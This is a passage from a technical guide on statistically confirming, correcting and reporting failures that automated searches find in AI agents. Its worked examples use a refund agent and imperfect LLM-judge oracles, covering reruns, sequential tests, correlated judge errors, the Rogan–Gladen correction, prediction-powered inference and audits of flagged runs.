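Suppose the agent fails in 10% of runs in ordinary configurations and in 50% when a misleading timeout occurs. The tester reruns each flagged configuration a fixed number of times and confirms it if enough reruns fail.

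| Reruns | Failures needed | Chance of confirming a 10% configuration | Chance of confirming a 50% configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 8.1% | 81% |
| 8 | 3 | 3.8% | 86% |
| 12 | 4 | 2.6% | 93% |

Eight reruns are a reasonable choice here. If 20 of 100 flagged configurations have a 50% failure rate, eight reruns each will confirm about 17 of them, along with about 3 of the other 80.

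Smaller differences take far more runs to detect. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates about 100 runs per scenario to detect a drop of 10 percentage points. At $5 to $15 per run, checking 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj therefore adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for cases with too little evidence, and uses a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Stopping early reduced the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments.

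The sequential test is easy to apply to the timeout. The tester keeps a ratio that starts at 1.

- A failure is five times as likely at a 50% failure rate as at 10%, so each failed rerun multiplies the ratio by 5.
- A pass is only 0.56 times as likely (0.5/0.9), so each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.56.
- If the tester accepts a 5% risk of confirming an ordinary configuration and a 10% risk of dropping a bad one, the limits are 0.90/0.05 and 0.10/0.95. The tester confirms the configuration when the ratio reaches 18 and drops it when the ratio falls to 0.105.

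Two failures in a row bring the ratio to 25, enough to confirm the failure, and four passes in a row bring it to 0.095, enough to drop the configuration. The test takes about six reruns on average, half as many as in the last row of the table, with similar error rates.

The run that triggered the flag must not count towards any of these results. The search selected the configuration because that run failed, so it would be a failure whatever the true rate is. If the true rate is 10%, including the triggering run raises the average estimate to 40% with two reruns and 20% with eight. In the sequential test, the triggering run would start the ratio at 5, and one more failure would be enough to confirm. When Huang and colleagues compared agents on a fixed set of tasks, they similarly left out all sibling tasks, because ProbeAgent had built those to make a particular agent fail.

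A reported failure can be real even if it doesn't recur in reruns. An agent that fails 10% of the time will pass eight reruns in a row 43% of the time. If, for example, a payment provider's records show that the agent paid twice in the original run, the failure is real, and the tester should list it as confirmed but not reproduced.

The oracle's systematic mistakes also affect reruns and the several flagged samples that *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting, so the second oracle should judge the reruns as well as the original run.

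### Choosing the second oracle

Suppose the second oracle is as accurate as the first, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and its errors are independent of the first oracle's. Of the 670 flagged runs, it keeps 162 of the 180 real failures and about 25 of the 490 spurious ones. This raises precision from 27% to 87% but discards 18 real failures.

If the second oracle repeats half of the first oracle's false flags, it still keeps 162 real failures but also keeps 245 spurious ones, and precision reaches only 40%. Its specificity over all good runs can still be 95%, so the tester needs to know its specificity on the good runs that the first oracle wrongly flagged.

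Two language-model judges can share many of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared the errors of judges that picked the better of two replies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, compared with 0.07 between leading commercial models and small open-weight models.

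If both oracles wrongly flag a share f of good runs and these errors have a correlation of ρ, the second oracle repeats this share of the first one's false flags:

f + ρ(1 − f)

The table applies the measured correlations to the 490 spurious flags, with f at 5% and the number of real failures held at 162.

| Error correlation | False flags repeated | Spurious failures left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
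| 0 | 5% | 25 | 87% |
| 0.07 | 12% | 57 | 74% |
| 0.56 | 58% | 285 | 36% |

This is only an illustration, because picking the better reply is a different task from judging an agent's run. It also makes the open-weight models look better than they are, since they were right only about 66% of the time. Even if its errors were fully independent, a second oracle with 66% sensitivity and specificity would keep 119 real and 167 spurious failures, for a precision of 42%. That is barely higher than with the accurate but similar judge, and the second oracle would discard a third of the real failures.

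Adding more judges doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was still wrong 9% of the time. (Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors are debatable.) A standard formula converts n judges with an average error correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

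n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, nine judges provide as much evidence as about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could provide more than about 2.6 would. Hossain and colleagues warn that this equivalent number of judges measures independent evidence and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. In their tests, a mixed panel of 11 judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges and the three leading models to only 1.4, yet the three models' majority vote was slightly more accurate (93.3% against 91.5%).

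A better way to get independent errors is to use different evidence. If a judge read the transcript during the search, the second oracle can be code that adds up the payments in the provider's records. If the search used a database comparison, a judge can read what the agent told the customer. The tester can then collect perhaps 40 good runs that the first oracle wrongly flagged and count how many the second also flags. If it flags two, the errors are close to independent, but if it flags 20, the precision is the 40% calculated above.

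The search must never see the second oracle's verdicts. If it does, it will start to favour configurations that fool both oracles.

### Checking the task and reading the run

Two very different oracles can agree on a spurious failure if the task is unsolvable. Suppose 50 of the 490 spurious flags come from tasks in which the search deleted the customer's order. The database contains no refund and the customer didn't get her money, so both oracles flag all 50. If their errors on the other 440 are independent, 72 spurious failures remain and precision is 69% instead of 87%. Removing the 50 unsolvable tasks raises it to 88%.

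The tester can find such tasks by running a reference solution in the exact configuration the search produced or, if the simulator is repeatable, by using a planner like AIProbe's.

A person then reads the remaining runs. At ten minutes each, the 187 runs still flagged after the independent second oracle's check take about 31 hours to read, compared with 112 hours for the original 670. The person can also settle questions that no oracle can, such as whether the policy permits what the agent did.

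### Testing the suspected cause in new tasks

ProbeAgent tests a possible explanation for a confirmed failure by running sibling tasks, which keep the suspected trigger but change the setting. For example, if the agent computed a total from a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a sibling task might ask it to query a database and save the result in another format. A language model then judges whether the agent made the same error, because the agent could also fail the new task for an unrelated reason.

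Huang and colleagues proposed 239 explanations, and 119 of them reached sibling testing before the budget ran out. An error counted as agent behaviour only if it recurred in at least two thirds of the siblings, with at least three tested.

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Recurred in no sibling | 48 |
| Met the criterion for agent behaviour | 20 |
| Recurred, but in too few siblings | 26 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

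A real weakness can fail to recur by chance, so the 48 explanations that recurred nowhere can't be counted as 48 spurious failures. The next table assumes three siblings with three runs each, and an error that is equally likely in every run. As in ProbeAgent, the error counts as recurring in a sibling if it appears in any of that sibling's runs.

| Chance of the error per run | Recurs in no sibling | Recurs in one | Recurs in two or three |
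|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 43% | 18% |
| 30% | 4% | 23% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 4% | 96% |

An error that the agent makes in a tenth of its runs would therefore be absent from all the siblings in about two cases out of five. The explanation may also identify the wrong trigger, so that the siblings preserve an irrelevant detail and leave out the real cause. If the refund agent paid twice because of a timeout, but the explanation attributes the error to the customer's angry tone, three siblings with angry customers and no timeouts will not reproduce the double payment.

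Recurrence also doesn't establish that the suspected trigger caused the error. In the first row, an error unrelated to the trigger would still meet the criterion 18% of the time. To test the trigger, the tester needs matching tasks without it, such as the same refund requests with a payment tool that responds normally. If the agent pays twice only when the timeout occurs, the result supports the timeout as the cause.

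### What triage achieved in software fuzzing

Researchers have used language models to sort the reports of ordinary fuzzers. *SmartOracle* (Srinivasan, Menzies and d'Amorim, 2026) does this for JavaScript engines, the programs that run web pages' code. Its fuzzer gives the same code to four engines and reports any difference in output. The fuzzer found about 10,000 differences in 48 hours, but most such reports are harmless because the language specification permits many differences. SmartOracle's agents consult the specification and run code in the engines before deciding whether to report a bug.

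SmartOracle reported 24 of 136 harmless differences as bugs, a false-positive rate of 18%. It also discarded 7 of 44 and 4 of 16 real bugs in two sets from earlier studies, and about 64 of 238 in a set that the lead author had labelled. Srinivasan and colleagues say that harmless differences can outnumber bugs by more than 100 to 1 in practice. At 100 to 1, SmartOracle's error rates would mean that fewer than 5% of the differences it reported were real bugs. When they tried it on current engines, it produced eight new bug reports. Developers had confirmed four, fixing one and giving the other three low priority, and had not yet confirmed the rest.

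*FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem closer to that of broken agent tasks. Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen uses language models to write small programs that call a single function with random inputs. These programs often skip checks that the full software would make first, and so cause crashes that could never happen in normal use. In one experiment, OSS-Fuzz-Gen classified 70% of 4,835 crashes as false positives. *FalseCrashReducer* adds an agent that examines the crashes still attributed to the software and decides whether normal use could trigger them. The agent dismissed 57% to 65% of those crashes.

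That figure doesn't measure the agent's accuracy, because dismissing 60% of the crashes at random would produce the same result. The paper also doesn't count how many of the dismissed crashes were real bugs. Amusuo and colleagues read 20 of the agent's analyses and found only 10 reliable. In a separate test, the agent reached the same conclusion three times in a row for only 137 of 200 crashes. Both triage systems used Gemini 2.5 models, so newer models may do better.

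Some of this also applies to agents. Many of the validation agent's mistakes arose because the previous stage had misidentified where or why the software crashed. A second oracle for agent runs should therefore receive the original log and database, without the first oracle's explanation. Amusuo and colleagues also suggest building the complete program and trying to trigger the crash through its normal inputs. For the refund agent, the tester could try to create the flagged order through the shop's website. If the website can't create an order with a negative price, a failure on such an order matters much less.

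A shop's refund policy leaves more cases undecided than the JavaScript specification does, so a triage agent has less to check its verdict against.

Finally, testers need to check the flags they dismiss during triage. In the refund example, the independent second oracle dismisses 483 flags, including 18 real failures. A random sample of 100 dismissed flags would contain about four real failures. That is enough to show that the confirmation steps are discarding real failures, but too few to estimate the number precisely.

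## Correcting and reporting failure counts

A tester who has confirmed some failures may want to report how often the agent fails, how many failures the search found, or both. The number found depends mostly on where and how long the tester searched, so a long list of failures does not necessarily mean a high failure rate.

### The failure rate and the failures found

A failure rate describes a defined population of configurations, such as all the refund requests a shop expects next month, whereas the number of failures found describes one search. Suppose the payment tool times out in 1% of real requests, and the agent fails in 40% of those and in 1% of the rest. Its failure rate is about 1.4%. A search that spends 80% of its runs on timeouts will find failures in about 32% of all its runs, even with a perfect oracle. Doubling the search budget roughly doubles the number of failures found,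 although the agent hasn't changed.

The tester could recover the overall failure rate by weighting the rate for each kind of request by how common that kind is (0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 1%). This works only if the search picked configurations at random within each kind, and most searches don't, because they return to configurations that looked bad. It's usually simpler to set aside part of the budget, say 2,000 of 10,000 runs, for configurations drawn at random from the population, and estimate the rate from those runs. The search can use the rest.

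### Correcting the rate for oracle errors

Random configurations don't remove the oracle's own errors. In the example with 10,000 configurations, the oracle flagged 6.7% of runs when the true failure rate was 2%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With failure as the positive class, it is

failure rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

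The numerator subtracts the flags the oracle would raise even if the agent never failed. The denominator, Youden's J, measures how well the oracle separates failures from good runs. It is 1 for a perfect oracle and 0 for one that guesses. With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the formula gives 0.017 / 0.85, or 2.0%.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the true specificity is 94% instead of 95%, the corrected rate is 0.8%. At 93%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero, which is impossible, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong.

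A corrected rate therefore needs an interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, gives one. Write q for the flagged rate among n runs, π for the corrected failure rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity. The tester has estimated s from h labelled failures and c from g labelled good runs. In these terms, the 95% interval is

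π ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)² c(1 − c)/g + π² s(1 − s)/h) / (s + c − 1)

The three terms under the root account for the uncertainty from the tested runs, the labelled good runs and the labelled failures. To make the interval reliable for small samples, Lee and colleagues first add one correct and one wrong verdict to each labelled group, and about two flags and two passes to the tested runs. They also shift the interval's centre slightly and cut off any part of it below 0% or above 100%.

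The table applies this to the 6.7% flagged rate, with 90 of 100 labelled failures flagged.

| Good runs labelled | Correct passes | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 380 | 0% to 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 0.2% to 3.6% |
| 4,000 | 3,800 | 1.0% to 3.0% |

In the top row, about 95% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so labelling more failures would barely help. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the labels between good runs and failures, which here gives about ten good runs for every failure.

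When failures are this rare, the oracle may not be worth using to estimate the failure rate. If people label 500 random runs and find 10 failures, their labels alone give an interval of 1.1% to 3.6% for the failure rate, narrower than the interval in the top row, which also took 500 labels. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats labelling alone, assuming it can score an unlimited number of runs. By their condition, an oracle with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity does so only if the failure rate is at least about 8%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, was accurate enough to beat labelling alone.

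### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative starts from the human labels and uses the oracle to make them more precise. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of the runs, and the estimate is

failure rate among labelled runs + λ × (flagged rate among all runs − flagged rate among labelled runs)

Suppose people label 1,000 of the 10,000 runs and find 25 failures, or 2.5%. The oracle flagged 7.5% of these 1,000 runs but only 6.7% of all runs, so the sample probably contains slightly too many failures. The original method sets λ to 1 and subtracts the whole difference of 0.8 percentage points, which gives 1.7%. A refined version, PPI++, uses the λ that minimises the variance, which is about 0.27 for this oracle and gives an estimate of 2.3%.

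Choosing λ well matters when failures are rare. With a true rate of 2% and 1,000 labels, the interval is typically about ±0.9 percentage points from labels alone, ±1.3 with λ at 1 and ±0.8 with the best λ. The original method, which fixes λ at 1, gives a wider interval here than the labels alone because the false flags add more noise than the true flags remove. As an oracle gets worse, the best λ approaches zero and PPI++ uses only the labels. The Rogan–Gladen formula instead becomes unstable, because it divides by J, which also approaches zero.

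### Reusing one set of labels

Labeling takes a lot of work, so a tester would like to measure the oracle's error rates once and reuse them for every new agent and search. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still gives a failure rate with no systematic error when failures become more or less common, as long as the oracle flags the same share of failures and the same share of good runs as before.

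Unlike the Rogan–Gladen formula, prediction-powered inference needs a calibration set with the same failure rate as the runs being counted. Suppose the tester deliberately built a calibration set in which half the runs are failures. The oracle flags 47.5% of that set, 2.5 points too few. With λ at 1, the tester would add those 2.5 points to the original 6.7% flag rate and report 9.2%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 2.0%.

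Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, objects that the oracle's error rates may change from one model to the next. A variation on the earlier example of two refund agents illustrates the danger. The oracle wrongly flags 5% of the first agent's good runs and 15% of the second's, but the second agent now fails half as often as the first.

| | First agent | Second agent |
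|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10% | 5% |
| Flagged rate | 13.5% | 18.8% |
| Corrected with each agent's own error rates | 10% | 5% |
| Corrected with the first agent's error rates | 10% | 16.2% |

The second agent is better, but the raw flags make it look worse, and the shared correction widens the margin. The extra flags raise its flagged rate by 9.5 points, and dividing by J increases that error to 11.2 points. With a weaker oracle, the division would increase the error further.

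Fiedler found such a reversal in real data. The language model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an academic test set. A Mistral Large judge was hardly better than guessing on Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) but more useful on Qwen's (J = 0.38).

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
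| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only PPI++ gave the right direction with any confidence, and it exaggerated the lead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, but a small difference doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

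Lee and colleagues and Fiedler agree that the shared correction works if the judge's error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues assume that they do because the same judge and prompt are used throughout. For agents, the evidence so far is mostly against this assumption. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three models judge code changes from 35 versions of a coding agent on 250 SWE-bench Verified problems. One of the judges, GPT-6 Sol, missed 2% of one version's failures and 69% of another's. For 20 pairs of versions and each of the three judges, Li then corrected the new version's score with error rates measured on its predecessor. The correction made the comparison between the two versions less accurate in 59 of the 60 cases, and the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

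Some of this increase would occur even with stable error rates, because dividing by a small J also amplifies chance variation. Li simulated judges whose errors depended only on the task and on whether the agent had succeeded. For these judges, the correction multiplied the average error by 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real judges.

The judges also missed more failures from more capable agents, even on the same problems, so a judge can overstate how much an upgrade has improved an agent. Li used the benchmark's tests to decide which attempts had failed, but those tests have faults. A separate GPT-5.5 reviewer disputed 41 of the 175 test failures that at least two judges had accepted as correct. These disputes were no more common for more capable agents, so faulty tests probably don't explain why the judges missed more of those agents' failures.

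A difference in error rates can also come from different definitions of failure. Li used judge models to grade old τ-bench retail runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's success rate was 9 points lower than Claude's by the database check, but 17.8 points higher by GPT-6 Sol's verdicts. The retail policy forbids calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this in every conversation, and GPT-4o did it in fewer than half of its successful ones. The database check doesn't test for this rule, but GPT-6 Sol cited it in about a third of its rejections of Claude runs that had passed the database check. A tester who counts broken rules as failures might agree with GPT-6 Sol on those runs.

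It is therefore safer to compare agents by labelling runs from each one, preferably on the same tasks. The oracle then saves little labelling work. In Li's simulated audits of 80 labelled tasks, the interval for the difference between two versions was 14.9 points wide with labels alone and 14.2 points wide with PPI++. Leading agents often differ by less than that. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found that neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in its tests.

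### Why adaptive search strains the correction

The oracle's error rates can change during a search even if the agent and the oracle stay the same, because the search changes the mix of configurations. In the earlier example with two regions, the oracle wrongly flagged none of the good runs in region A and 20% of those in region B. When the search split its runs equally, the overall specificity was about 90%. By the third round, 94% of the runs were in B and the specificity had fallen to 81%.

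The oracle flags 19.1% of runs in the third round. If the tester corrects this figure using the error rates measured in the first round, the formula gives a failure rate of 9.9%, but the true rate is 0.3%. A search that follows the flags moves towards the configurations where the oracle's specificity is lowest, so the error of a fixed correction will tend to grow as the search continues.

The intervals also treat the runs as independent draws, even though an adaptive search chooses each configuration based on earlier verdicts. Fiedler lists adaptive data collection among the settings that the analysis doesn't cover. Measuring error rates separately for A and B would fix this example, but in practice nobody knows in advance which regions matter. The runs set aside at random avoid the problem because the search doesn't influence them.

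### Auditing the flags

Estimating how many real failures a search found is easier, because the tester doesn't need the oracle's error rates. People read a random sample of the flagged runs, and the tester multiplies the share they confirm by the total number flagged. If they read 100 of the 670 flagged runs and confirm 27, the search found about 180 real failures. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of 19% to 36% for the share, or roughly 130 to 245 failures. The interval is slightly too wide because the formula doesn't account for the sample covering 15% of the list. At ten minutes per run, reading the sample takes about 17 hours, compared with 112 for the whole list.

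The result holds however the search chose its configurations, as long as the sample is drawn at random from the whole list. Reading only the runs with the highest severity scores, or only those from the start of the search, would not work. In the example with regions A and B, 20% of the flags in the first round were real. Applying that share to all 486 flags would give an estimate of 97 real failures, when there were 38.

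Language models can do some of the reviewing. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 150 runs, each labelled independently by two models from different companies. For each recorded failure, the models chose between a genuine failure, a checker error, a broken task and "unclear". People then reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and a random 30 of the 76 on which they agreed. The remaining 46 labels rest on the models alone. Because models often make the same mistakes, the only check on those labels is the human review of the 30 agreements.

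### Auditing the passes

To estimate how many failures the oracle missed, people have to read runs that it passed. Such an audit can change a result considerably. On SWE-bench Pro, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) classified 71 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 104 passes as violations, but none of GPT-6 Astra's 96, so an audit of one model's passes could not have been used to correct the other's score.

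Missed failures are often rare, which makes them hard to count. In the refund example, 20 of the 9,330 passed runs are failures, or about one in 470, so a sample of 100 passed runs would probably contain none. Reading 1,000 takes 167 hours. If people find 2 failures in those, the interval for all the passed runs is about 5 to 68 missed failures, and the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 73% to 97%. When a sample of n runs contains no failures, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n, so finding none in 300 runs is compatible with about 90 missed failures among all the passed runs.

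A second oracle can help find failures that the first one missed. If it has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and its errors are independent of the first oracle's, it will flag about 484 of the passed runs, including 18 of the 20 missed failures. People reviewing the flagged runs would then find one real failure in every 27, instead of one in 470 among all the passed runs. But proving that few failures remain among the other 8,846 runs still requires a large random sample of them.

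### Runs that nobody can decide

Sometimes the stored record doesn't show whether the agent failed. If the log of a refund run ends with a timeout and nobody saved the payment provider's records, a reader can't tell whether the customer got the money.

Testers treat undecided runs in different ways. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, leaves an attempt out of the pass rate if no repeat produces a valid grade. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* has its judge deny credit for any criterion it can't verify and mark the evidence as missing. Suppose that in a search of 100 runs, 60 pass, 20 fail and 20 are undecided. Leaving out the undecided runs gives a failure rate of 25%, and counting them as failures gives 40%. The 25% rate is accurate for the whole search only if the undecided runs failed about as often as the others. That is doubtful in a failure search, because a broken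 tool can both cause a failure and erase the evidence of it.

Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, report a range instead. They compare each finished run's stored record with a checklist based on the benchmark's own definition of success. The record either supports the claim of success, contradicts it or leaves it unknown. With P supported passes and U unknown cases among N runs, the success rate lies between

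P/N and (P + U)/N

The lower bound treats every unknown case as a failure, and the upper bound treats every one as a success.

| Benchmark | Reported success | Evidence bounds | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% |
| τ³-bench retail | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% |
| MiniWoB | 40.0% | 39.3% to 39.3% | 0.0% |
| AppWorld | 73.3% | 73.3% to 73.3% | 0.0% |

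AndroidWorld's range is wide because records are missing, mainly of the phone's state after the run, so saving more evidence would narrow it. τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench, needs a better checker instead. Almost every run on it can be judged a success or a failure, but the reported score is about 6 points above the upper bound. According to Chen, the audit covered 300 τ³-bench runs, and the benchmark's verdict disagreed with the recorded actions in 24 of them.

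These bounds describe one fixed set of runs and don't account for chance variation, so they are not confidence intervals. They also depend on the checklist, which, like any other oracle, can contain mistakes.

The same method works for an audit of flags, with confirmed failures in place of passes. Suppose the 100 sampled flags include 12 undecidable ones besides the 27 confirmed failures. Then between 27% and 39% of the flags are real failures, or about 181 to 261 of the 670. Adding the sampling uncertainty at both ends widens this range to roughly 130 to 325.

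### What to report

Benchmark developers often leave out information that readers need to judge a score. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten agent benchmarks and found that none met all of the study's reporting criteria, and eight didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. A report on a failure search needs to include only a fairly short list of items. The table gives them for two invented searches against the refund agent, one that injects timeouts and one that rewrites the refund policy.

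| | Timeout search | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Runs tried | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs flagged | 278 | 670 |
| Oracle version | judge model, prompt and code of 1 September | same |
| Sensitivity | 90% (83% to 94%) | 90% (83% to 94%) |
| Specificity | 99% (97% to 99.6%) | 95% (92% to 97%) |
| Flags read, chosen at random | 100 | 100 |
| Confirmed failures among these | 65 | 27 |
| Undecided cases among these | 2 | 12 |
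| Estimated real failures, undecided cases counted both ways | 155 to 210 | 130 to 325 |
| Replay rule | at least 3 of 8 reruns fail | same |

Each search found 180 real failures. The policy search reports more than twice as many failures as the timeout search because the oracle wrongly flags 490 of its good runs, compared with 98 of the timeout search's. The audited estimates overlap and show no clear difference between the searches, but someone who saw only the number of flags would conclude that rewriting the policy is the better way to find failures.

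The replay rule belongs in the list because it can change a count of failing configurations as much as the oracle can. In the earlier example, where 20 of 100 flagged configurations had a 50% failure rate, requiring failures in at least two of three reruns would confirm about 12 configurations, and requiring at least two of five would confirm about 23. The tester should also report the number of failures confirmed but not reproduced.

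If the report also includes a failure rate, it needs to state the population the rate refers to, the correction method and the source of the labels. A comparison of agents needs the oracle's error rates on each agent, because the oracle's mistakes can change how the agents rank, as they did in Chen's τ-bench runs.
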